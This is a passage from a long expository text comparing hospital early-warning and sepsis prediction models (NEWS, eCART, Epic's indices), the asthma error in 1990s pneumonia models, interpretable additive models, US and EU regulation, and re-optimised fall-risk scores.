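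The chart's openness helped the college correct a fault. Some people with chronic lung disease have an oxygen saturation of about 90% even when they are well, and the scale above gives them 3 points at every check. After feedback about such patients, the college gave NEWS2 a second oxygen scale, which gives no points for a saturation of 88% to 92%.

### Three commercial rivals

eCARTv5, a product of the company AgileMD, is a gradient boosting model with 97 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and the time of day. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe how they trained it on 901,491 admissions to hospitals in Illinois. They divided each stay into 8-hour blocks and trained the model to predict, from the data at the start of a block, whether the patient would die on the ward or move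 to intensive care during it. Few blocks ended that way, so they discarded enough of the uneventful ones to make the two kinds equally common.

Two of eCART's four most important inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours. NEWS uses only the latest values. If the invented patient's breathing rate had reached 30 overnight and then settled at 23, NEWS would still give her 2 points for it in the morning, whereas eCART would also take the 30 into account.

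The Epic Deterioration Index comes from Epic Systems, the record-software company that also supplies the End of Life Care Index. The software recalculates the Deterioration Index every 15 minutes. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues, 2021), Epic has not published the model's structure or weights, or how it was trained. The Rothman Index is another proprietary score, on which a lower value means a sicker patient.

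### The comparison at seven Yale New Haven campuses

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared these scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System between March 2019 and November 2023. They defined deterioration as death on a ward or direct transfer from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. Deterioration occurred in 16,693 stays, or 4.6%.

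To calculate AUROC, the researchers picked one random moment from each stay, compared all the scores at that moment, and repeated this 100 times. This stopped long stays, which produce thousands of scores, from dominating the result. To compare alerts, they used a NEWS of 5 as the moderate threshold and, for each other score, chose the threshold with the closest sensitivity.

| Score | AUROC | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught | Stays flagged per catch | PPV within 24 hours | Median warning (hours) |
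|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 | 5.3 | 17.3% | 22 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 107,208 | 13,719 | 7.8 | 8.7% | 28 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 | 8.2 | 9.5% | 31 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 | 6.5 | 6.9% | 20 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 | 8.9 | 6.3% | 31 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 | 9.5 | 8.2% | 26 |

eCART had the highest AUROC at every campus. It caught almost as many deteriorations as NEWS, 84% in both cases, while flagging 41,540 fewer stays. Over the 56 months of the study, that is about 24 fewer patients a day for staff to check across the seven campuses, or three to four per campus. If each check took 20 minutes, the system would save about eight hours of staff time a day.

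The reduction in repeated alerts would be larger, because a patient can stay above the threshold for many readings in a row. NEWS was at or above 5 in 6.0% of all its readings, while eCART was above its threshold in 3.3%.

The PPV column is stricter than the column before it, where a flag counts as a catch if the patient deteriorated at any later point in the stay. For the PPV, a reading above the threshold counts as correct only if the patient deteriorated within 24 hours. By that standard, about five in six readings above the threshold were false alarms, even for eCART.

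The researchers set the high thresholds for the other scores to match the specificity of a NEWS of 7. At these thresholds, eCART caught 76% of the deteriorations and flagged 3.7 stays for every deterioration it caught. NEWS caught 67% and flagged 4.6 stays for each, while the Epic index caught 54% and flagged 4.2.

### Reading the warning times

A longer warning isn't always better, since a score that flagged every patient on arrival would give the longest warning and be useless. NEWS gave nine hours more warning than eCART at the moderate threshold, but this may be partly because it flagged many more patients, some of them days before anything happened.

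At the high threshold, the median warning was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS, 1 for the Epic index and 0 for the Rothman Index. These figures make the two weakest scores look slower than they were, because Edelson and colleagues counted every missed deterioration as a warning of zero hours. The Rothman Index missed 52% of deteriorations, so its median had to be zero, however early its other warnings came. The Epic index's main fault was missing 46% of deteriorations. More than nine in ten of those it caught must have had at least an hour's warning, so its median of one hour is a poor guide to how early those warnings came.

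### How far to trust eCART's lead

The researchers had conflicts of interest. Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, and Edelson, Churpek and Carey all helped develop eCART. But the patients were not in the model's training data, which came from Illinois.

The outcome may also favour eCART. About four in five of the deteriorations included a transfer to intensive care, a decision that depends on how many beds are free and how cautious the doctor is, as well as on how ill the patient is. A model trained on past transfers learns some of these patterns, and eCART was trained to predict the same outcome the study measured. But eCART also did best when the researchers counted only deaths, so its lead doesn't come entirely from predicting what doctors will do.

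Staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, while the researchers calculated eCART and the point scores afterwards. If an alert led to treatment that prevented a deterioration, the researchers would have counted that useful alert as false. If an alert prompted a transfer that would not otherwise have happened, the score would have looked better than it was. The results were similar at campuses with and without mobile alerts, which suggests neither effect was large.

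Calculating a score afterwards can also overstate its accuracy, because staff may have corrected or backdated entries by then. Churpek and colleagues measured this effect on 162,335 hospital stays. eCART's AUROC was 0.817 for scores calculated live and 0.825 for scores recalculated from the stored records. This 0.008 difference is far smaller than eCART's lead over any other score in the Yale comparison.

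Other comparisons give boosted models a similar lead over NEWS. Churpek and colleagues tested eCART on 1.77 million admissions to 21 hospitals outside Illinois, probably including some of the Yale patients, and its AUROC was 0.834 against 0.766 for NEWS. Cummings and colleagues tested PICTURE, an XGBoost model, on 21,740 stays in Michigan, and its AUROC was 0.819 against 0.745 for NEWS. The gap was about 0.07 in all three studies, although each team had built the model it tested. *MultiCardioNet* summarises a review by Linnen and colleagues that also found an average gap of 0.07 between statistical models and point scores across six studies.

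This gap is about six times the 0.012 by which XGBoost beat the 4C score for covid-19. But NEWS uses seven current observations, whereas eCART has 97 inputs and a record of the past day, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity. An earlier version, eCARTv2, was a logistic regression, and its AUROC in the 21 hospitals was 0.775, only 0.009 above that of NEWS. The new version added boosting, trends over time and more recent training data all at once, and Churpek and colleagues can't say how much each contributed.

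(Their table even shows the old version slightly ahead in the largest of the three health systems, by 0.812 to 0.807, although the text says that eCARTv5 did best at every hospital. The old version's figures for two of the systems are probably swapped, since its results in later data from the same systems are the other way round.)

A point score could also use the past day's highest breathing rate, as the intensive-care cards use daily extremes. No one in these studies tested such a score, so a readable score with better inputs might close part of the gap.

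eCART's users also give up the simple account that NEWS offers. A nurse can see that the invented patient's breathing contributed 2 of her 6 points. Churpek and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting their model as a limitation and suggest adding post-hoc explanations. PICTURE already has them, in the form of Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs.

### A public point score against a secret index

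At Yale, the Epic index flagged 6,170 more stays than NEWS at the moderate threshold but identified 370 fewer deteriorations. At one campus, even MEWS ranked patients slightly better than the Epic index did. Edelson and colleagues report that Epic's software covered 48% of American acute-care hospital beds in 2022. Epic had not published a peer-reviewed study of how it developed and validated the index, and US regulators had not cleared it, although they had cleared eCART and the Rothman Index.

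In Michigan, unlike at Yale, the Epic index outperformed NEWS, with an AUROC of 0.763 against 0.745 in the same 21,740 stays. When Cummings and colleagues instead used each patient's highest score during the stay, the two were nearly equal, at 0.803 and 0.797. Among 607 covid-19 patients, the gap was wider, at 0.803 for the index and 0.746 for NEWS when they scored each observation separately. They counted needing a ventilator as deterioration, which may explain some of the difference from Yale.

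Edelson and colleagues report that the Epic index also appeared to beat NEWS at Vanderbilt University. The comparison there counted calls to the rapid response team, a group of critical-care staff who come to the ward, as deterioration. If staff made those calls partly because the Epic score was high, the index was predicting events it had helped cause.

On this evidence, the Epic index and NEWS perform about equally well, and which is better depends on the hospital and the outcome. That is a poor result for a commercial product, since NEWS is a free chart. It is also a reason for hospitals to run NEWS alongside any score they buy, because they can calculate it from stored vital signs and use it as a baseline without the vendor's help.

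### The Epic Sepsis Model and its replacement

Epic also sells a model that warns of sepsis. Its first version, released in 2018, was a penalised logistic regression with a secret formula, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, its AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, so it missed two thirds of the cases and flagged about eight stays for each case it caught.

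Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

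One likely cause was the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order arrives too late to help. Unlike the timing fault in the Wuhan covid-19 tree, this fault would have been visible in a published list of inputs, and a doctor who saw "antibiotic order" there could have questioned it before any hospital switched the model on.

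Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and each hospital retrains it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 stays in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The more complex model was better at all four sites, though local retraining and changes to the inputs may have contributed as much to the improvement as boosting.

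It still raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. If every score above the threshold triggered an alert, staff would receive 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make them more accurate. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting.

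The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available and excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. If those count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

Many of the patients in such studies are also easy to classify. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system, so its scores could not influence doctors. The AUROC was 0.89 over 198,494 visits, but 68% of these visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Most of them had little risk of sepsis, so they were easy to rank below a very sick patient. Among patients admitted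 through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

The AUROC also depends on the definition of sepsis. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.89 under a common research definition, 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reports, and 0.85 under one used for public health monitoring. At one plausible threshold, staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients to find one with sepsis under the research definition.

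Epic responded to a meta-analysis of its prediction tools by telling Vaidya, a health technology journalist, that the studies had largely tested first-generation models and that the company advises customers to validate its tools locally. However, Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025.

### Whether fewer patients die

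An alert can save a life only if it gives staff new information, they act on it, and the treatment works. The Royal College wrote in 2017 that evidence was beginning to emerge that NEWS had saved lives. But a later Cochrane review concluded that conventional warning scores and rapid response teams may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths in hospital, according to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

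The effect of a score is hard to isolate. The 2026 review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* covers 20 studies, including a Belgian trial with 69,656 patients. Hospitals in the trial introduced NEWS together with a standard way of reporting concerns and a four-hour training course for nurses, so any benefit could have come from the training. Many other studies compare deaths before and after a hospital adopts a score. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* (2016) that other changes at the same time can distort such comparisons.

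Randomised trials of computer alerts have had mixed results. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarises a trial of 19,116 patients at an American hospital. The alerts accurately identified patients who would die or need intensive care, but sending the alerts to the nurse manager in real time made no difference to either outcome. Kim and colleagues describe two later trials. In CoMET, staff could see a display of each patient's predicted risk, but patients did no better. In CONCERN, a warning system that uses nurses' documentation significantly reduced deaths, but mostly in the hospitals where its developers had built it.

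Some non-randomised studies are more favourable. Edelson and colleagues cite lower mortality among high-risk patients after hospitals introduced an earlier version of eCART, and after the health care company Kaiser Permanente introduced the Advance Alert Monitor. With eCART, staff also rechecked vital signs more often and moved patients to intensive care sooner, which makes it more plausible that the tool itself lowered mortality. A small study at Stanford suggested that Epic Deterioration Index alerts reduced the need for emergency care. Stanford set the alert threshold at 65, which would have caught only 30% of the deteriorations at Yale.

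Such results can easily mislead, as a Korean study from 2026 shows. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 patients flagged by DeepCARS, a deep-learning model. Staff reassessed or treated some of them within 24 hours, and 1.06% of this group had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest (roughly 15 arrests against 31). After adjustment for other differences, the risk of death in hospital was 35% lower in the group that staff had reassessed or treated.

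But the staff's response determined which group each patient was in. A patient whose heart stopped 20 minutes after the alert, before anyone arrived, may have been counted as not reassessed. Staff may also have chosen not to reassess some dying patients because further treatment would not have helped. Either would make responding to alerts look more effective than it was.

Kim and colleagues, some of whom work for VUNO, the maker of DeepCARS, have since run a randomised trial of the model. Four Korean hospitals began with conventional warning scores and switched to DeepCARS one after another in random order, so the trial tests whether replacing simple scores with a black box prevents cardiac arrests. Recruitment ended in March 2026, and the team expects results in 2027. DeepCARS needs only four vital signs, fewer measurements than NEWS.

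The trial may be too small to detect a real benefit. Kim and colleagues planned it assuming that 6.7% of patients with an alert would have a cardiac arrest under usual care, and that DeepCARS would reduce this by 40%. If the true rate is close to the 2.07% in the earlier study, there will be only about a third as many arrests as they planned for.

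## The asthma error in pneumonia models and what auditors can check

In a pneumonia project from the 1990s, researchers found a dangerous error because they could read one of their models, whereas reading the covid-19 tree from Wuhan would not have revealed its timing fault. The pneumonia researchers wanted to predict which patients doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment would be cheaper than a hospital stay and more comfortable for people with mild pneumonia.

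*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia in 78 American hospitals. About 11% of these patients died. The researchers built the models on 9,847 patients, using up to 46 variables, and tested them on the other 4,352.

One of the eight models was a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple units that each compute a weighted sum and apply a fixed curve to it. The network had about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues called it a black box because they could not easily inspect what it had learned or add medical knowledge to it. Another model was a rule learner, which produces if-then rules.

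### The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death

A typical rule predicted low risk if a patient was under 23 and had a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how a second program chose which rules to keep. If the chosen rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side.

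The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classed as low-risk. The researchers reached that rate by making the program weight one missed death as heavily as 30 false alarms. The resulting rules classed 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of those died.

On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner also produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

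Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, but 20% would die at home. The hospital records contain only the 5% death rate, so a model trained on them predicts that these patients have a lower risk than the average of 11%. If doctors used the model to decide whom to send home, they would withhold the treatment that had made the risk low.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the error, because those patients received the same treatment. Cooper and colleagues knew their data had this weakness. They explicitly assumed that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that sent patients home at random could test this assumption, but they considered such a trial unethical.

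The published evidence for the story is thin. Caruana worked on the original project, but the account appeared about twenty years later, and neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper mentions the asthma rule. Caruana and colleagues do not report how many patients had asthma or what share of them died.

### What the project gave up by rejecting the neural network

The project group decided that neural networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. According to Caruana and colleagues, the group was confident that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. The group could have corrected that error, but it did not know what other errors the networks contained. For example, if pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct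 it by changing one weight.

The table gives the AUROCs for two datasets. The second comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some treated in hospital and others at home. It predicted "dire outcomes", which included death within 30 days, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care.

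| Model | Death, 14,199 patients | Dire outcome, 2,287 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | about 0.86 | 0.863 |
| Rule learner | not reported | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | not tested |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | not tested |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | not tested |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | not tested |

All the printed figures in the first column come from Caruana and colleagues, who give none for the network but write that it beat logistic regression by about 0.02.

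The group's decision did not require giving up the full 0.089 by which the network's AUROC exceeded logistic regression's in the second dataset. The regression had an AUROC of 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients and fell to 0.774 only when trained on all 1,601, a drop the researchers suspected came from their method of choosing variables. The group could also have used the rule learner's 35 rules, which were far more readable than the network, an average of ten networks with about 15,000 weights each. The rules' AUROC was within 0.012 of the network's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

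The models also performed similarly on the larger dataset. Of the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. Cooper and colleagues calculated that they would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and the other models.

In 2005 the researchers still presented the neural network as their best model, subject to further testing. It would have admitted 43% of the 686 test patients, whereas doctors had admitted 59%. The researchers estimated that this reduction could save American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year without increasing the number of dire outcomes at home. But 132 of the 394 patients whom the network would have sent home had been treated in hospital. The estimate depends on those patients doing equally well at home, an assumption that fails for asthma.

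### Generalised additive models

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model (GAM), the sum of curves that Knight and colleagues used in building the 4C score:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

Logistic regression converts a sum z, called the log-odds, into a probability. It is the special case of a generalized additive model (GAM) in which every curve is a straight line. In a GAM, the curve for temperature can be high at both ends and low in the middle.

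The researchers also used GA²M, a version that adds pairwise terms such as f(age, cancer), which lets the effect of cancer depend on the patient's age. A reader can view each pairwise term as a grid coloured by risk. The pneumonia model has 46 single-variable curves and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairwise terms.

The program builds the model in three steps.

1. It uses gradient boosting to learn the single curves, but restricts each small tree to one variable. Adding up the trees for a variable gives a staircase with many small steps, much like a point score with very narrow ranges and fractional points.
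2. It looks for pairs of variables that explain the remaining errors and ranks them.
3. It adds the highest-ranked pairs and uses cross-validation to decide how many to keep.

The researchers repeated the training on 100 random samples of the patients and averaged the results. They used the variation between samples to see which parts of a curve were uncertain. Microsoft later released an open-source version of this method, the explainable boosting machine, which Zhu and colleagues compared with their intensive-care scorecards.

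Suppose a 30-year-old has pneumonia and a temperature of 41.6°C. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. The published curves subtract about 0.27 for being under 50 and add about 1 for a fever that high. If the other terms add nothing, the total is −1.47 and the risk is 19%.

If the patient also has asthma and the asthma term subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure), the risk falls to 15%. Someone editing the model can set the term to zero, which returns the risk to 19%, or change it to plus 0.3, which raises the risk to 24%. Neither edit changes the other curves. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not change the overall risk much.

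The model with pairs had a slightly higher AUROC (0.858) than the random forest (0.846). AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, describes it as being as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. With about 450 deaths in the test set, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the exact order of the models is uncertain.

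The doctors on the original project had used cut-points to divide each continuous variable into ranges, such as ten age bands, for logistic regression. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model these ranges instead of the original values, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

The method also did well on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers trained the models on 195,901 patients with 3,956 variables and tested them on another 100,823. The additive model with pairs had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.784 for boosted trees, 0.767 for a random forest and 0.752 for logistic regression. But the model has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to review carefully, so the researchers sorted the terms by how much each added to a particular patient's risk. That helps a doctor understand one prediction, but an auditor could still miss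 an error in a term that rarely ranks near the top.

### Finding the asthma term and other suspicious patterns

The pneumonia model is small enough to read in full. Its asthma graph shows a lower risk for patients with asthma, the same pattern the rule learner found. Caruana and colleagues propose removing the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They found several other patterns that a doctor or data specialist might question.

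| Pattern in the model | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease lowers the risk | These patients get earlier or more aggressive treatment |
| A history of chest pain lowers the risk | These patients get earlier or more aggressive treatment |
| Heart rates from 40 to 120 appear to make no difference | The database recorded them all as zero |
| A blood urea nitrogen of zero lowers the risk | Zero means that the result was normal or missing |
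| Risk jumps at about 67 and 86 | Retirement, changes in treatment or chance |
| Risk falls after 100 | The data include very few patients this old |

The patterns for lung disease and chest pain could be as dangerous as the one for asthma. The researchers wanted to investigate both before deciding whether to edit them. No one on the original project had noticed either pattern, even though they had readable rules and a logistic regression. The rule sets for the larger dataset averaged 204 rules each, so important patterns may have been hard to spot.

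An auditor also has to know exactly what each variable means. Cooper and colleagues list the chest-pain variable as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. Caruana and colleagues, using the same data, call it a history of chest pain, which suggests an earlier heart problem. A low-risk curve for "chest pain" could be an error under one label and reasonable under the other. The papers also differ on whether the blood pressure variable is systolic or diastolic.

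Caruana and colleagues discovered from the heart-rate curve that the database had stored normal values as zero. Cooper and colleagues had already explained this in a note beneath their list of variables, so reading the documentation would have revealed the problem without any model.

### What an audit can miss

Someone who knows the medicine has to look at the curves. A statistician might see nothing wrong with the asthma term, because it matches the data and improves the predictions. Correcting it would probably lower the AUROC slightly, since the test patients with asthma also received intensive care. An auditor who accepted only edits that improved the AUROC would therefore leave the error in place. In a talk, Caruana (2017) argued that even a model with excellent test results is unsafe until a human expert can understand and edit it.

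The expert also has to choose the new value without much help from the data. Setting the asthma term to zero treats these patients as average, but their risk at home may be much higher. The hospital records do not show how much higher, because they contain no patients treated at home.

Other variables can carry the same error after the edit. Many people with asthma wheeze, and wheezing is one of the 46 variables. If the researchers removed asthma and retrained the model, the curve for wheezing could shift downward to compensate. The count of a patient's other diseases could also absorb some of the effect, because it includes asthma. Deleting the asthma curve without retraining prevents this shift, but the remaining curves may already contain part of the error.

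A readable model also does not show which variables are missing. None of the 46 variables records whether a patient went to intensive care, and nothing in the asthma curve indicates that treatment is the explanation. Finding that explanation required knowing how hospitals handled patients with asthma.

The curves do not show when staff took the measurements, either. Cooper and colleagues used the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, and a doctor deciding whether to admit someone would not have all of those yet. As with the Wuhan tree, an auditor would have to read how the researchers collected the data to notice this.

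Some strange curves are hard for even an expert to judge. In *Development and validation of an interpretable neural network*, Lee, Samad and colleagues (2021) used 59,985 operations from one institution to build an additive model that predicts death after surgery, with a small neural network for each variable. In the model, less time under anaesthesia was linked to a higher risk of death. They suggest this may be because there were so few very long operations. Or surgeons may have stopped some operations early because the patient was dying. An expert cannot tell from the curve alone which explanation is right.

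Their results also show that flexible curves do not always predict better. The additive model had a slightly higher AUROC than logistic regression, at 0.921 against 0.912, but a lower average precision, at 0.176 against 0.207. Average precision estimates the area under the precision-recall curve and is useful here because fewer than 1% of patients died.

### Testing a black box for the same error

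Auditors can also test a black box for an error they already suspect. They could enter the same patient's data into the neural network twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the predicted risks. Caruana and colleagues agree that the asthma error could have been fixed. The project group could have removed asthma from the inputs or retrained the network without asthmatic patients. It could also have relabelled those patients as deaths in the training data, although this would have confused needing intensive care with dying.

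The researchers were more worried about errors that nobody suspected, but they could have looked for these by changing the network's 46 basic variables one at a time, which would have taken only an afternoon. This would probably have revealed the patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain as well as asthma. The network's opacity was therefore a weaker reason to reject it than the story makes it seem, at least for errors that involve a single variable.

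Errors that involve combinations of variables are much harder to find. A neural network might underestimate the risk only for young women with asthma and a normal temperature. Its 46 variables form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and the network can use any of them. The additive model uses only ten pairs and no larger groups, so an auditor can see everything that affects its predictions by looking at its 56 terms.

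Testing one variable at a time can also produce unrealistic patients, such as someone with severe wheezing but no lung disease. The network's predictions for such patients may be odd only because its training data included few of them. Outsiders may not be able to run these tests on a secret model.

### The FDA's independent-review test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that supports health professionals' decisions if it meets four criteria. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria but is not legally binding.

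To be exempt, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information and support a professional's judgement without replacing it. The fourth criterion, the most relevant to black boxes, is that the software must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

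The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs, training data and test results in plain language, and that the software flag missing or unexpected values for the patient. But the agency does not ask for a formula that a doctor can work through by hand. A developer can describe its general approach as machine learning, and the same recommendations apply to complex and proprietary software.

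In its guidance, the FDA does not consider software for time-critical tasks to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

One example in the FDA's revised guidance is software that predicts death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant. If the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it. Software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and trigger immediate action remains a device. The guidance is more lenient than an older FDA chart, which classed all risk scores for a disease as devices. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that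 the agency still has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical.

Software that calculates a published point score, such as the 4C score for covid-19, could therefore be exempt if doctors use it for non-urgent decisions. A program that calculates NEWS2 and calls for an urgent response would probably be a device because of that urgency, even though a nurse can check the sum in seconds. A black-box deterioration alert such as eCART would be a device for the same reason.

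The recommended description might have given doctors a clue to the asthma error, because it would have shown that all the training patients were in hospital. But a developer could follow the guidance without listing the effect of every variable, so the asthma pattern could remain hidden.

### US rules for tools in health records

A separate US rule, HTI-1, applies to companies that make certified electronic health record software. It covers tools that learn relationships from training data and use them to make predictions or recommendations. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the rule's definition of these tools does not depend on their risk or intended use.

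The rule requires "source attributes", which are facts about how a tool was made and should be used. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists, among others, the tool's developer, funding, output, intended use and unsuitable uses. The company must also describe the training and test data, and disclose whether the tool uses certain demographic or social information. Users must be able to open a plain-language description from the record software. The certification text, *Decision support interventions* (2025), also requires the software to let selected users activate these tools.

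A point score can fall under the same rule as a neural network. Predictive tools may include algebraic equations, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*. If a health-record company supplied the 4C score as a predictive tool, it would have to describe the score's data and purpose, much of which is already in the published paper. For a black-box alert, the rule could give hospitals information they would otherwise struggle to get. But it does not require the company to publish the formula, so an auditor still could not check each variable's effect.

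The US government's HTI-5 proposal would remove the requirement for these descriptions, often called model cards, along with 34 of the 60 certification criteria for health record software, according to Mondaq's *HTI-5 The Great Health IT Deregulation*. The comment period ran until 27 February 2026. Without the requirement, hospitals that want this information would have to ask for it in their contracts.

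### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on high-risk systems, including AI for emergency patient triage and AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for triage systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

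The Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their training data for possible biases and keep technical documentation. They must design each system so that the hospital can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override its output. The Act does not ban black boxes or require a model whose output someone can calculate by hand.

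NEWS2 probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. It is less clear whether the Act covers software that runs a point score learned from data. A black-box deterioration alert sold as a medical device would usually be high-risk, and its supplier would need to explain how to interpret the scores.

The Act also gives public auditors more access than hospitals usually have. Market surveillance authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. They could then test a secret model for patterns like the asthma error, but would still need someone with the medical knowledge to recognise one.

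## Rebuilding hospital scores with optimisation and with AI agents

Experts set the points in many hospital scores by judgement, but researchers can now recalculate them from patient records. A team at Johns Hopkins did this for a form that nurses use to assess patients' risk of falling. A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) also used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to search doctors' notes for the variables.

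### New points for a fall-risk form

Nurses at Johns Hopkins complete the Fall Risk Assessment Tool once per 12-hour shift. It has 18 yes-or-no items in seven categories. A total below 6 means low risk, 6 to 13 means moderate risk, and above 13 means high risk. The form published by Johns Hopkins (2007) classifies anyone with more than one fall in the six months before admission as high risk without adding up a score.

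Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, recalculated the points from about 54,000 stays at three hospitals in 2022 and 2023. They labelled some patients high-risk and others low-risk. They then looked for points that would lift high-risk patients above both cut-offs and keep low-risk patients below both. A patient with a total of s adds this penalty:

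high-risk label: ½ ln(1 + e^(6 − s)) + ½ ln(1 + e^(13 − s))

low-risk label: ½ ln(1 + e^(s − 6)) + ½ ln(1 + e^(s − 13))

A high-risk patient with 9 points adds 2.03 to the total penalty, nearly all of it for scoring below 13, while one with 15 points adds 0.06. A low-risk patient with 9 points adds 1.53, mostly for scoring above 6. The program weights the high-risk and low-risk groups equally and chooses the point values that minimise the total penalty. Like GroupFasterRisk, it accepts medical constraints. No item can have negative points, and a worse answer on age, equipment or medication cannot score less than a milder one.

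The table compares the old and new points. The last column comes from a companion paper, *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025), which used data from the same hospitals but gave the high-risk label only to patients who fell.

| Item | Old points | New points (2026) | Points from actual falls (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60–69 / 70–79 / 80 or over | 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.6 / 1.0 / 1.4 | 0 / 2 / 2 |
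| Incontinence | 2 | 2.9 | 6 |
| Urgent or frequent toilet visits | 2 | 3.4 | 7 |
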